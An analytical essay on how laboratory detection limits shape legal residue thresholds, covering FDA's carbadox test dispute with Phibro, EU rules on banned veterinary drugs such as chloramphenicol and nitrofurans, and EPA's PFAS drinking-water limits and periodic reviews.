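Whether the liver with 0.1 ppb of the marker is lawful depends on which of the two approved tests is used. Its marker level is a sixth of Rm. If the marker is still 40 percent of the residue, the liver contains 0.25 ppb of carcinogenic substances, a sixth of what FDA considers safe to eat every day for a lifetime. If risk is proportional to dose, the lifetime cancer risk is about one in six million.

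### Which test will a company offer?

The company that wants to sell the drug also has to supply the test. Under the 1987 definition, it lost nothing by supplying a very sensitive one, since the threshold stayed at Rm. Since the 2002 rule took effect, any sensitivity beyond Rm has lowered the threshold, so farmers have to wait longer between an animal's last dose and slaughter. If the marker in the example halves every five days, it takes about 17 more days to fall from 0.5 to 0.05 ppb, and during that time the farmer is feeding an animal that already meets FDA's risk target. A drug with a shorter waiting period is easier to sell, so the company has good reason to offer a test that only just qualifies.

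FDA acknowledged that waiting periods might lengthen "in theory" and expected the loss to companies to be very small, though it had no data to estimate it. Nobody commented on the proposal. The loss will be small if companies choose tests that barely qualify.

The rule does limit how insensitive a test can be. FDA expects the test to measure the marker reliably at Rm, not just detect it, and so predicted that the detection limit would usually be below Rm. By the usual formulas, a test with a quantitation limit of 0.6 ppb has a detection limit of about 0.18 ppb. But FDA defines the detection limit for these drugs as the lowest concentration at which the test can confirm the marker's identity, which may be higher than the formulas give. It also accepts any reasonable and generally recognised procedure for estimating that limit, so a company has some choice of procedure too.

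A test that barely qualifies still protects consumers to the standard FDA has chosen if FDA has calculated Rm correctly. That protection depends on the assumed relationship between the marker and the carcinogen. If the marker disappears from the liver faster than the carcinogen does, meat that exceeds Sm can test negative.

### Carbadox

Pig farmers mix carbadox into feed to control dysentery and other bacterial infections and to make pigs grow faster. The drug causes cancer in mice and rats, so its approval depends on the 1962 exception. STAT (2023), citing the campaign group Food Animal Concerns Trust, reported that carbadox was the only feed additive still approved on that basis. Phibro Animal Health took over responsibility for the drug from Pfizer in 2001.

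FDA first approved carbadox in 1972, and in January 1998 it approved the test that later caused problems. The test measures quinoxaline-2-carboxylic acid (QCA), a breakdown product that FDA considers harmless. FDA set a limit of 30 ppb for QCA in liver. In October 1998 it cut the waiting period before slaughter from 70 days to 42, because a study showed that QCA fell below 30 ppb within the shorter period.

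The limit had no established connection to cancer risk. FDA had calculated So and Sm for desoxycarbadox, the most potent known carcinogen in the residue, but it never required data showing how much desoxycarbadox remained at a given QCA level, so it had no Rm. FDA thought it didn't need one because the studies it reviewed had detected no carcinogenic residue beyond 72 hours after the last dose. It took "not detected" to mean that the carcinogens were gone, the mistake Sullivan had warned about in 1962.

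Later measurements contradicted that belief. In 2003 an international expert committee on food additives reviewed studies from the manufacturer that had measured desoxycarbadox 15 days after the last dose, the last day of sampling. Codex then withdrew its limit for carbadox. According to Food Animal Concerns Trust (2023), Canadian researchers found in 2009 that they could detect desoxycarbadox in pig tissue with no detectable QCA. If that is right, a more sensitive test for QCA would not solve the problem, because even tissue with no QCA at all could still contain the carcinogen. Advocacy groups quoted by CBS News say the European Union banned carbadox in 1999 and Canada banned it in 2006.

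FDA told the manufacturer in 2005 that the QCA limit might no longer be appropriate, and it spent the next decade asking for studies to establish the missing relationship. In 2011 it ordered the company to hand over all its relevant data. In 2016 FDA proposed to withdraw the drug's approvals. Bates (2024), in *Phibro Animal Health Corporation v. Califf et al*, records that the director of FDA's veterinary centre recommended granting most of Phibro's request for a hearing, but FDA never held one. It dropped the proposal in 2020 and decided to revoke the test first.

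FDA relied on *Hess & Clark* to justify this order of events. Under that decision, the Delaney Clause does not apply while an approved test remains in force and finds no residue, so evidence from other tests could not trigger the clause. FDA held a public hearing in March 2022 and revoked the QCA test on 7 November 2023. On the same day it again proposed to withdraw carbadox's approvals, this time on the ground that the drug had no approved test.

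The fixed test thus protected the drug for 18 years after FDA first told the manufacturer of its doubts. The law's design explains only part of the delay. FDA's 1987 regulations required a known relationship between the marker and the carcinogen, but FDA waived that requirement in 1998. FDA also failed to publish the test in the Federal Register, which the regulations require. And it could have revoked the test long before 2023, since nothing in *Hess & Clark* prevented it.

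### Phibro's defence

Phibro argued that the relationship could be calculated. Its expert estimated that when desoxycarbadox in liver falls to 0.915 ppb, QCA is at 28.49 or 28.61 ppb, depending on the study. FDA replied that even by these figures the existing 30 ppb limit was too high, because a liver with 29 ppb of QCA would pass despite containing too much desoxycarbadox. The objection is fair but minor, since lowering the limit to 28 ppb would meet it.

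FDA's main objection was that the expert had counted only desoxycarbadox. The regulations treat every residue of a carcinogenic drug as carcinogenic unless FDA has judged it harmless, and FDA has cleared only QCA and one other breakdown product. A study from the 1998 application used a radioactive label to measure all residues of the drug and found a total of 13.3 ppb in liver after 70 days. QCA made up 9.9 percent of that, which left about 12 ppb, or 13 times Sm.

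That figure reflects ignorance as much as danger, since nobody has shown that the remaining 12 ppb causes cancer. Phibro maintained that carbadox turns into desoxycarbadox and then into QCA, and that any other products exist "only fleetingly". A study published in 2022 identified six others, but its test couldn't detect anything below 20 ppb, so it cannot show how long they last at the levels that matter. The law makes the company responsible for resolving such doubts. According to FDA, Phibro submitted one study plan for review, in 2006, and apparently never carried it out.

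The company also pointed to the 42-day waiting period. Its expert estimated that desoxycarbadox falls to 0.915 ppb after about 23 days, which leaves a margin of 19 days. FDA answered that an inspector with a piece of liver cannot tell when the pig last ate the drug, so only a concentration can show whether the meat is safe. The margin would protect consumers if farmers observed the waiting period and desoxycarbadox were the only carcinogen present, but it cannot replace the test that the exception requires.

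As an alternative, Phibro proposed measuring desoxycarbadox directly with a test that the Canadian Food Inspection Agency uses, which has a detection limit of 0.015 ppb, 61 times lower than Sm. FDA rejected the proposal because desoxycarbadox is only part of the carcinogenic residue, so the agency still could not calculate Rm. Phibro's expert estimated that the Canadian test would detect desoxycarbadox until day 75. If FDA had accepted the test, farmers would have had to wait until then under the 2002 definition, even though the meat met the risk target after 23 days on the same estimates. A less sensitive test, with a limit of 0.9 ppb, would have let them slaughter the pigs about seven weeks earlier.

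Phibro and pig producers also argued that losing the drug would do more harm than good. They cited an estimate, from a survey of veterinarians, that 53.5 million more pigs would fall ill each year, costing the industry $5.3 billion over ten years. Some warned that farmers would turn to antibiotics that doctors need for human patients. Opponents replied that swine dysentery is rare in the United States and that farmers in countries without carbadox control it by other means. FDA treated these arguments as irrelevant to whether the test met the legal requirements. The Delaney Clause does not allow the agency to weigh a drug's benefits against its cancer risk.

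### The lawsuit and the position in late 2026

Phibro sued in January 2024, arguing that FDA had never before removed an animal drug in two steps and that doing so deprived the company of a formal evidentiary hearing on whether the test was valid (Phibro, 2024). Phibro said FDA would already have settled the main issue before any hearing on the drug. FDA answered that the statute guarantees the opportunity for a hearing before FDA withdraws a drug, but not before it revokes a test. It added that Phibro could still present evidence for the old test or a new one when contesting the withdrawal.

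In October 2024, Judge Bates of the federal district court dismissed the case as premature, without deciding who was right, because the FDA commissioner had not yet ruled on Phibro's request for a hearing and might still grant one. The veterinary centre had recommended in May that the commissioner refuse the request. Meanwhile, Phibro could lawfully keep selling the drug, and FDA was not advising people to change what they ate. The judge also noted that any challenge to an actual withdrawal would have to go to an appeals court (Koblitz, Snow and colleagues, 2024, *From the Porcine to the Ridiculous to the Court of Appeals*).

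The hearing request was still pending in November 2025, when the Consumer Federation of America (2025) urged FDA to complete the withdrawal. FDA appears not to have ruled by late 2026. Carbadox has therefore been on sale for three years without an approved test for its carcinogenic residues, although Food Safety Magazine reports that the existing residue limits still stand.

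## What happened in European food control when any detectable trace counted?

Carbadox stayed on the American market partly because only a result from FDA's approved test could trigger the ban. In 2001, European law on banned veterinary drugs, by contrast, had neither an approved test nor a permitted level. If an official laboratory confirmed any amount of such a drug in food, the food was unlawful. This was a best-method rule, so as laboratories bought better instruments, inspectors began rejecting shrimp, chicken and egg powder that would have passed a few years earlier.

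### Two banned drugs and a new way to find them

The antibiotic chloramphenicol in rare cases causes aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. The nitrofurans, a group of cheap antibacterial drugs, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Toxicologists could not establish a safe daily intake for either, so the EU banned both from use in food-producing animals instead of setting a residue limit. It banned most nitrofurans in 1993, according to Kennedy's *Analytical methods for nitrofurans*, and the last one, furazolidone, in 1995.

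For years laboratories checked for nitrofuran use by testing for the drugs themselves, which was close to useless because animals break them down quickly. A fragment of the molecule, however, binds to the animals' tissue and stays there for weeks. Kennedy's laboratory in Belfast had never found furazolidone in a Northern Irish pig, but when it tested 200 pig kidneys for AOZ, the fragment that furazolidone leaves behind, 16 percent contained it. A more sensitive test for furazolidone would still have missed most of this use because the drug was no longer there, so chemists had to choose a different marker.

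An EU research project then developed a method that used an expensive type of mass spectrometer to detect the fragments of all four main nitrofurans. Thailand's veterinary laboratory had been able to measure the drugs themselves only down to 10 micrograms per kilogram (µg/kg, or parts per billion). With the new method, it could detect AOZ at 0.04 µg/kg.

### The alerts

EU countries report food that they stop at the border through a shared rapid alert system. FAO counted the cases involving fish and shellfish.

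| Year | All border cases | Chloramphenicol | Nitrofurans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 127 | 0 | 0 |
| 2000 | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| 2001 | 174 | 44 | 0 |
| 2002 | 429 | 102 | 89 |

FAO attributes the rise to the strict testing the EU imposed on shrimp and other food from Southeast Asia. FAO/WHO's *Introduction* to the report of an August 2004 workshop in Bangkok attributes the first findings mainly to better methods. Both probably mattered. Imported shrimp contained between 1 and 10 µg/kg of chloramphenicol, and two older methods that FDA reviewed had detection limits of 1 and 5 µg/kg. More testing with those methods would therefore have caught only some of the contamination.

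The EU suspended imports of Chinese animal products in 2002, and its fish imports from China fell from 217,000 tonnes to 115,000 in a year. Vietnam, Thailand and Pakistan had to submit every seafood shipment for analysis. Malik's *Case Study* records that European authorities found AOZ in nine consignments of Indian egg powder in 2003. Indian exporters had tested their egg products for nitrofurans before shipping, and laboratories in Germany had confirmed the results. But those tests were for the drugs themselves or used less sensitive methods.

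The new tests also exposed farmers inside the EU. An investigation in Portugal found nitrofuran residues on 47 farms, most of them chicken farms. So the surge in alerts came partly from farmers using banned drugs, which the old tests had missed, and not just from more sensitive instruments finding irrelevant traces.

### One consignment, several limits

The law was the same throughout the EU, but its effect depended on which laboratory tested the goods. Phongvivat's *Nitrofurans Case Study* lists the reporting levels that national laboratories used. The table applies the levels in force in spring 2003 to an imaginary consignment of shrimp containing 0.4 µg/kg of AOZ.

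| Country | Reporting level for AOZ (µg/kg) | Shrimp with 0.4 µg/kg |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.3 | Rejected |
| Netherlands | 0.5 | Accepted |
| Belgium, Italy | 1.0 | Accepted |
| France | 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the test's performance that day | Either |

The same problem affected real consignments. In May 2003 a laboratory in Hamburg found 0.7 µg/kg of semicarbazide, the marker for the drug nitrofurazone, in a pooled sample of Thai soft-shell crab. The laboratory's reporting level was 0.5 µg/kg, so 2,500 kilograms of crab were sent to be destroyed. The crab would have passed under the Belgian or Italian level.

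Importers noticed the differences, and some landed their goods in other member states before moving them to the United Kingdom, where they faced no further tests. Traders who could choose their port could therefore have their goods tested by the least sensitive laboratory in the EU. In mid-2003 the UK raised its reporting level for AOZ from 0.3 to 1.0 µg/kg, partly because of these diversions. The chairman of its expert committee on carcinogens had advised that the change would make no meaningful difference to the risk. Kennedy reports that exporters who couldn't choose their port complained that they had to match the most sensitive laboratory.

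The gap across the Atlantic was wider. According to FAO, laboratories in the EU and Canada could detect less than 1 µg/kg of chloramphenicol, while the American detection limit was 5 µg/kg. A test in New York would therefore miss 3 µg/kg in shrimp that was unlawful in Rotterdam, even though the United States also prohibited the drug in food animals. In June 2002 the FDA announced that it would sample more imported shrimp and crayfish because some US states and other countries had found low levels of the drug (FDA, 2002). It later brought its detection limits closer to the European and Canadian ones.

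Some findings near the detection limit were wrong. Jaap Hanekamp, a Dutch critic of the European policy, described a German trial in *Zero tolerance both problematic, ‘ever-moving’* (Global Seafood Alliance, first published October 2003). Laboratories received some shrimp with known amounts of added chloramphenicol and some with none added. Half the laboratories reported the drug in the shrimp with none added. Hanekamp allows that these shrimp might have contained a natural trace, but an importer would have lost the goods either way.

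Thailand's government spent about $7.2 million on six of the new instruments, staff to run them, and chemical standards. Thai poultry exports to the EU fell 12 percent by weight in 2002, then recovered in 2003 to more than their 2001 level. Phongvivat estimates that the value of exports in 2002 was about 20 percent below what it would have been with normal growth. These figures leave out the losses of farmers whom processors paid less, or not at all, when their chickens tested positive.

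### A minimum for laboratories becomes a limit for food

The Commission first responded by trying to improve the weakest laboratories. Decision 2002/657, the predecessor of Regulation 2021/808, introduced the *minimum required performance limit*, a concentration that every official laboratory must be able to detect and confirm. (Anti-doping authorities use a similarly named level.) The European Commission (2003) applied this requirement to chloramphenicol and the nitrofuran fragments in March 2003. According to AromaLAB, a commercial testing laboratory, the limits were 0.3 µg/kg for chloramphenicol and 1.0 µg/kg for each nitrofuran fragment.

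The name led many people to mistake the performance limit for a limit on food. Kennedy explains that it was a benchmark for laboratories. A laboratory that could not confirm chloramphenicol at 0.3 µg/kg had to improve its method, but one that could confirm it at 0.05 µg/kg still had to treat food containing that amount as unlawful.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision 2005/34/EC* (2005) turned the benchmark into a legal limit, which many people had thought it already was. From 19 February 2005, an imported consignment at or above the performance limit broke the law, and the authorities had to order its destruction or send it out of the EU. A consignment below the limit could enter the food chain, but the authority kept a record of the finding and had to inform the Commission and the other member states if it saw a recurrent pattern. The decision gives four confirmed results in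 six months, for the same drug and the same origin, as an example.

This replaced a best-method rule with a fixed-method rule. A laboratory that bought a better instrument would now record more detections but would no longer reject more food. The Commission justified the change by citing the need for uniform controls and a principle of EU food law that lets regulators consider whether controls are feasible. It did not argue that 0.3 µg/kg of chloramphenicol was safe, and it later acknowledged that it had based these limits "solely on analytical considerations".

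### Reference points for action

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/1871* added a check on safety. It replaced the 2005 decision with *reference points for action*, which apply to both imports and food produced in the EU.

To set one, the Commission consults the EU's reference laboratories about the lowest concentration that official laboratories can identify with a validated method. The reference point must be the lowest level they can achieve. The Commission then compares that level with a screening value, the daily dose that EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, uses as a cautious stand-in for a full toxicological study. The screening value is 0.0025 µg per kilogram of body weight for substances that may damage DNA, 0.0042 for those that act on the nervous or reproductive system, and 0.22 for most others, including drugs against infections. The level is safe if

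screening value ÷ food intake ≥ lowest concentration laboratories can achieve

Suppose people eat 5 grams of the food per kilogram of body weight each day, which is 300 grams for someone who weighs 60 kilograms, and laboratories can achieve 0.2 µg/kg. For a drug that may damage DNA, the calculation is

0.0025 ÷ 0.005 = 0.5 µg/kg

This is above 0.2, so a reference point of 0.2 is safe. For a drug in the least worrying group, the same division gives 44 µg/kg, but the reference point is still 0.2 because the regulation requires the lowest achievable level. Food could contain 200 times that amount and still pass the toxicological check. The check can show that laboratories' methods aren't sensitive enough, but it can't be used to justify a higher reference point.

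If laboratories could achieve only 1 µg/kg, the first drug would fail. If better methods are unlikely soon, the Commission can then ask EFSA for a full assessment of that drug. If the assessment is inconclusive, the reference point has to be low enough to "stimulate improvement" in the laboratories, so the limit then affects what laboratories can measure as well as depending on it.

The three substances now on the list did not go through this screening. EFSA judged that they needed individual assessments, which it published between 2014 and 2016. EFSA was uncertain about the risks from chloramphenicol and the nitrofurans, and the Commission concluded that laboratory tests should become more sensitive so that authorities could enforce the lowest possible concentrations. The European Commission (2004) had added the third substance, malachite green, a dye that some fish farmers have used against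 fungus and parasites, to the list of performance limits at 2 µg/kg.

| Substance | Old limit (µg/kg) | From 28 November 2022 (µg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Chloramphenicol | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Nitrofurans, each fragment | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Malachite green and its breakdown product, combined | 2 | 0.5 |

The Commission gave laboratories three years to prepare for the new values. It must also review the values "regularly" to keep them at the lowest achievable levels, though the regulation sets no interval. If it does so, the limits will fall over decades as instruments improve, in steps and with notice.

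The amendments so far have dealt with a different problem. In 2023 the European Commission exempted gelatine, milk powder and several other processed products from the limit for semicarbazide unless they also contain other nitrofuran residues (*EU Published Amendments Regarding Reference Points for Nitrofurans and Metabolites*, from the compliance firm RegASK). *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/2858* (2024) changed how the nitrofuran limits apply to collagen, the protein used to make gelatine.

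Britain left the EU before the lower values took effect, and its version of the European Commission's regulation contains both the old and the lower values. One article applies the lower values in the annex, while another keeps the old performance limits as reference points, with no end date. Shrimp with 0.2 µg/kg of chloramphenicol is therefore unlawful under the first article but not the second.

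### Two simpler limits in EU law

European pesticide law avoids most of this procedure. Regulation 396/2005 sets a default limit of 0.01 mg/kg (10 µg/kg) for any pesticide in any food where no specific limit applies. This is about 67 times the reference point for chloramphenicol. The default was based on what laboratories could routinely measure, but it does not fall when they improve. The Commission can set a different default for a particular pesticide, taking account of the routine methods available. An exporter can therefore plan around the 0.01 mg/kg limit for years, whereas the limit for a banned veterinary drug stays under review.

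The EU treated unapproved genetically modified (GM) crops much like banned drugs, so any trace of one made a cargo unlawful. Regulation 619/2011 relaxed this rule for animal feed, which may contain less than 0.1 percent of a GM variety that a non-EU country has approved and the EU is still assessing, or of one whose EU approval has expired. This figure, known in the regulation as the minimum required performance limit, is the lowest level at which official laboratories got acceptably consistent results. The exception does not cover food for people, in which the same trace can still be unlawful.

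### Should the limit follow instruments or harm?

All these limits were originally based on what laboratories could measure. Hanekamp and Wijnands argued in 2004 that such limits have no bearing on public health. They pointed out that no process can remove every molecule of a substance, so better instruments will eventually find traces of banned drugs in almost anything. They call this problem the "vanishing zero". They cite a Dutch estimate that the cancer risk from chloramphenicol residues in food was at least 5,000 times smaller than one in a million.

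One proposal was to set a level of 0.5 µg/kg below which regulators would treat any banned drug as toxicologically insignificant, however good the instruments became. Its proponents also appealed to hormesis, the disputed theory that small doses of a poison can be beneficial, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. The European Commission later used a different method to set the same limit for nitrofurans and malachite green. Its limit for chloramphenicol is less than a third of the proposed level.

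The Bangkok workshop reached a similar view. FAO's *Progress of analytical methods and impact on international trade* concluded that reporting levels depended on what a region's laboratories could detect rather than on the risk to consumers. Analytical methods had become ten times more sensitive since the early 1990s, and the experts expected the same disputes to recur. Ten years later Hanekamp wrote, in Food Safety Magazine's *Regulating the Low-Level Presence of Chemicals in Foods* (2014), that "detectability still trumps toxicological relevance". The 2019 regulation only partly addressed this criticism, because its safety check can never raise a limit.

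Defenders of low limits reply that a limit on a banned drug exists to catch illegal use, which even a harmless amount can prove. Residues shrink with time, and AOZ remains detectable in pig tissue for up to seven weeks after the last dose, so a harmless trace may remain from a full course of treatment. If the law tolerated that trace, a farmer could use the drug, wait long enough and sell the meat legally. Critics of "tolerance limits" feared that such limits would make banned drugs legitimate and lead to systematic abuse, which Kennedy lists among the conflicts that regulators had to resolve. The regulation partly follows this reasoning. It allows food below the reference point to be sold, but the authorities must still investigate any confirmed finding, however small, for signs of illegal treatment.

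This reply is convincing when a marker comes only from the drug, but semicarbazide has other sources. Azodicarbonamide, a chemical that some bakers add to flour and manufacturers use in the seals of jar lids, can break down into it. Bleaching can also produce it. Phongvivat reports that the Thai laboratory found between 15.5 and 374 µg/kg in five samples of bleached pepper and none in five unbleached ones. The laboratory also retested 82 processed foods and ingredients in which it had found semicarbazide, this time after washing out whatever was not bound to tissue, and found none in 63 of them. An exporter could therefore lose a cargo of breaded chicken because the breadcrumbs contained semicarbazide.

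Soil bacteria also make chloramphenicol, and researchers have found it in herbs and grass that animals eat. At very low concentrations, a positive test is therefore weaker evidence that a farmer broke the law, even if the measurement is perfect.

If the purpose is to catch illegal use, the limit should be at the lowest concentration that other sources are unlikely to explain. Finding that concentration requires surveys of feed, ingredients and untreated animals, not just a better mass spectrometer. The EU has reasoned this way about semicarbazide. Crayfish contain it naturally at levels above 0.5 µg/kg, so the 2019 regulation applies the limit to them only once authorities have established illegal use by other means.

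Testing a different tissue can also help more than using a better instrument. Kennedy reports that nitrofuran fragments build up in pigs' retinas. Six weeks after the last dose, they remained at 100 to 13,800 µg/kg, enough for older and cheaper instruments to detect. Inspectors could test retinas at a slaughterhouse in the exporting country, but they would still need the mass spectrometer to check a container of frozen chicken breasts at a European port.

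## How do water laws set limits while laboratories keep improving?

Water regulators have more reason than food inspectors to keep a limit stable. An inspector can turn away a container of chicken, but a town with a contaminant in its wells usually has to build a treatment plant, which takes years. Some limits still in force date from the 1980s, although laboratories can now measure a tenth of those amounts or less.

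### A health goal and an enforceable limit

Under the US Safe Drinking Water Act, EPA sets two numbers for most contaminants in tap water. The first is a health goal, the level at which no harm is known or expected, with a margin of safety. Suppliers do not have to meet it. The second is an enforceable limit, which EPA generally has to set as close to the goal as is feasible. Feasibility depends on whether large city suppliers can afford to remove the contaminant and whether laboratories can measure it.

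EPA judges the second point by the *practical quantitation level*, the lowest concentration that laboratories across the country can reliably measure in routine work. Unlike a quantitation limit, which describes one test in one laboratory, this level describes what a supplier can expect from an ordinary commercial laboratory. If the health goal is zero and treatment is affordable, EPA typically sets the limit at the practical quantitation level. If the goal is higher than that level, EPA generally sets the limit at the goal.

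EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) bases some limits on what laboratories can measure and others on health goals. PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that break down very slowly and are used in products such as stain repellents and fire-fighting foam. EPA concluded that two of them, PFOA and PFOS, probably cause cancer and that no dose is known to be free of risk, so it set their health goals at zero. It set the limit for each at 4.0 parts per trillion, the lowest level laboratories could reliably measure. For three other PFAS (PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA), the health goal is 10 parts per trillion. Laboratories can measure these chemicals at levels between 3 and 5 parts per trillion, so EPA set the limits at the health goal.

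A better instrument could therefore justify a lower limit for PFOA but not for PFNA. The PFOA limit is a fixed-method rule, set at the lowest level laboratories could measure when EPA collected its data. It doesn't mark a safe level, because EPA states that the level without expected harm is "well below" the limit of 4.0.

Laboratories have no standard test for a few contaminants, including acrylamide, which gets into drinking water from polymers that suppliers use to treat it. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2024), the report of its latest review of drinking-water limits, explains that suppliers instead certify in writing that their products meet a specification limiting how much acrylamide goes into the water, so nobody has to measure it at the tap.

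### How EPA arrived at 4.0

EPA calculated the figure of 4.0 for a national survey of contaminants it did not yet regulate. It needed a concentration that all participating laboratories could report reliably, and it based the figure on studies that several laboratories carried out between 2017 and 2019.

For each laboratory, EPA first estimated the lowest true concentration at which a future measurement would, with 99 percent confidence, fall between 50 and 150 percent of that concentration. It then used the spread among laboratories to estimate a level that 75 percent of laboratories nationwide could achieve, and took the upper 95 percent confidence limit of that estimate. The result was 4 parts per trillion for both chemicals.

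The first step allows a fairly wide error. A laboratory that barely qualifies could test water containing 4.0 and report anything from 2.0 to 6.0. If its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true value, their standard deviation is about 19 percent, roughly twice the 10 percent that chemists conventionally accept at a quantitation limit.

The second step involves a policy choice, because chemistry does not require the figure of 75 percent. If EPA had based the limit on what the best quarter of laboratories could do, it would have been lower. The date also affects the limit. In an earlier survey, from 2012 to 2016, the corresponding levels were 20 parts per trillion for PFOA and 40 for PFOS. With those figures, the same procedure would have produced a limit five times higher for PFOA and ten times higher for PFOS, even though the chemicals were just as toxic.

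Suppliers may use either of two tests, Method 533 and Method 537.1. Both separate PFAS by liquid chromatography and identify them by mass spectrometry. The tests cover different but overlapping sets of PFAS, and each can measure all the regulated ones. Some commenters asked EPA to accept modified versions, but EPA refused because it wanted consistent data. Anyone who develops another test can apply for approval.

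### Objections from both sides

Many commenters opposed setting the limit exactly at the practical quantitation level because they were concerned about how suppliers would operate. A supplier tries to keep its water somewhat below the limit, so it has to know how close it is. If measurements below 4.0 are unreliable, it may not learn that a filter is failing until its water is already over the limit. Some commenters proposed limits of 5.0 or 10.0 to leave a margin.

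EPA answered that it had used the same approach since 1987 for benzene, vinyl chloride and other chemicals, and that suppliers had managed. It added that an operator can still use an imprecise reading of 3 parts per trillion as a sign that the carbon in a filter needs replacing. Both methods require a laboratory to show that its blanks contain less than a third of its reporting level, so the laboratory must be able to detect PFOA at about 1.3 parts per trillion, even if it cannot measure the chemical precisely at that level.

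Others wanted a lower limit, since the goal was zero and some laboratories could already measure less than 4.0. EPA replied that nobody had shown that three-quarters of laboratories could do so. A lower limit might also leave suppliers with too few laboratories to choose from.

EPA's own data give these critics some support. Of the 53 laboratories that applied to take part in the survey, 47 (89 percent) confirmed that they could report 2 parts per trillion or less by Method 533. The required share was 75 percent. But these laboratories had chosen to apply and already owned the instruments, and their confirmation was not based on the calculation that produced 4.0. EPA took the result as evidence that most laboratories can screen for smaller amounts. It also suggests that good laboratories could already measure below the limit when EPA adopted it.

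### Results below 4.0 count as zero

A supplier that tests quarterly complies if the average of its last four results is no higher than 4.0. In calculating the average, it enters any result below the practical quantitation level as zero. Suppose the four results are 3.9, 3.9, 5.0 and 3.9. Their ordinary average is

(3.9 + 3.9 + 5.0 + 3.9) ÷ 4 = 4.175

which rounds to 4.2, above the limit. The official average is

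(0 + 0 + 5.0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.25

which the supplier reports as 1.3, less than a third of the limit.

The table applies the same rule to other sets of results, all in parts per trillion.

| Quarterly results | Ordinary average | Official average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 | Complies |
| 3.9, 3.9, 5.0, 3.9 | 4.2 | 1.3 | Complies |
| 5.3, 5.3, 5.3, 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Complies |
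| 16.0, 3.9, 3.9, 3.9 | 6.9 | 4.0 | Complies |
| 4.1, 4.1, 4.1, 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | Breach |

Water that averages 6.9 can therefore comply while water that averages 4.1 does not. The fourth row shows close to the highest levels a supplier could have and still comply, because a single result above 16 puts it in breach immediately. The rule gives suppliers much of the margin they had asked for, and EPA cited it in its reply to them.

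Some commenters objected to counting readings below 4.0 as zero. They argued that zero is a worse estimate than an imprecise reading, that it makes the average too low, and that EPA's rules for similar contaminants don't require it. EPA replied that laboratories differ in what they can measure below 4.0. If low readings counted, a supplier with a good laboratory could be in breach while a neighbour with the same water and a weaker laboratory was not. EPA also didn't want suppliers to spend heavily on treatment because of imprecise readings. States may set stricter rules and count low readings if a laboratory can show that they are accurate.

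This is a good reason for treating all laboratories alike, but the number doesn't have to be zero. EPA could have told every supplier to enter 2.0 for any result below 4.0, whatever its laboratory could detect. The first example would then average 2.75. Water with no PFOA would average 2.0 and still comply, while the fourth row would average 5.5 and breach the limit. EPA asked for comments on a different substitute, about 1.3 for any result where the laboratory detected the chemical but could not reliably measure it. Most commenters who discussed that option opposed it, because the outcome would again have depended on the laboratory.

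Low readings affect how often a supplier must test. If every result in the first round is below 2.0, the supplier needs only one sample every three years. If some later quarterly results are above 2.0 but all are below 4.0, the state can let it test once a year. Suppliers must also list any finding of 2.0 or more in their annual water report to customers. A report could therefore list three findings of 3.9, even though each counts as zero in the official average.

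### The review every six years

Laboratories will probably soon measure levels below 4.0 routinely, and EPA expects them to improve. Since 1996 the Safe Drinking Water Act has required EPA to review each drinking-water rule at least every six years and revise it "as appropriate". A revision must maintain or increase the protection of health. EPA would therefore find it hard to raise a limit again if laboratories turned out to be less capable than it had thought, so it has a reason to wait for solid evidence before lowering one.

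In the review, EPA first sets aside contaminants it is already dealing with elsewhere. For the rest, it looks for new evidence on health effects and then asks whether the practical quantitation level could be lower. To judge this, it uses the lowest levels that laboratories report in routine monitoring, the detection limits of approved methods, and the results of proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse samples of known content. If a lower level looks possible, EPA estimates how many people drink water that contains the contaminant above that level. The rule becomes a candidate for revision only if a lower limit offers a "meaningful opportunity" to improve health, or to save money without reducing protection.

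The fourth review, published in July 2024, covered 22 chemicals whose limits EPA had set above their health goals because laboratories could not reliably measure lower concentrations at the time. For 17 of the 22, EPA found evidence that the practical quantitation level could now be lower. It proposed no revisions. The table shows five of the 17, with concentrations in micrograms per litre.

| Chemical | Limit | Level EPA used to check for a benefit | Systems averaging above that level | People they serve |
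|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 5 | 0.5 | 83 (0.16%) | 320,000 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 5 | 0.5 | 90 (0.17%) | 767,000 |
| Vinyl chloride | 2 | 0.5 | 24 (0.05%) | 307,000 |
| Trichloroethylene | 5 | 0.5 | 297 (0.57%) | 12.8 million |
| Tetrachloroethylene | 5 | 0.5 | 432 (0.83%) | 15.8 million |

EPA's reasoning is persuasive for the first three. Few systems have average concentrations above the lower level, so a new limit would change little nationally, though it could still matter to people who drink from those systems.

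The last two are harder to dismiss. Trichloroethylene is the solvent in Smith's example of how "not detected" can hide an unacceptable risk. EPA set its limit in 1987 and named both solvents as candidates for revision in 2010. In 2024 it withdrew them as candidates, saying a lower limit would reduce risk only minimally. It also cited limited resources, competing work and the burden on states. EPA may be right about the health benefit, since a system can average more than 0.5 and still be far below 5. But the limits did not change in the 14 years between the two decisions.

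No review in more than twenty years has led EPA to lower a limit because laboratories could measure smaller amounts. The first review, in 2003, produced one candidate, the rule on coliform bacteria. The second added two water-treatment chemicals that have no standard test and two solvents, trichloroethylene and tetrachloroethylene. The third named eight rules on microbes and disinfection. The two solvents are the only ones of the 22 that have ever been candidates, and EPA has dropped both.

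The scheduled review thus requires EPA to consider better tests but not to act on them. A limit set at the practical quantitation level is likely to stay there for decades unless a new limit would clean up many people's drinking water. PFOA and PFOS could meet that condition. EPA estimated in 2024 that between 6 and 10 percent of the systems covered by the PFAS rule would exceed at least one of its limits, a far larger share than for any chemical in the table. EPA left the new rule out of the fourth review and plans to examine it once enough monitoring data are available. The fifth review is due by July 2030.

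### The proposals of May 2026

Suppliers have until 26 April 2029 to meet the PFAS limits. EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026) would let suppliers in states that have not yet taken over enforcement of the rule apply for two more years, to 26 April 2031. The PFOA and PFOS limits would remain at 4.0 ng/L. EPA cites construction, money and a shortage of trained operators as reasons, and does not argue that laboratories cannot measure 4.0 ng/L.

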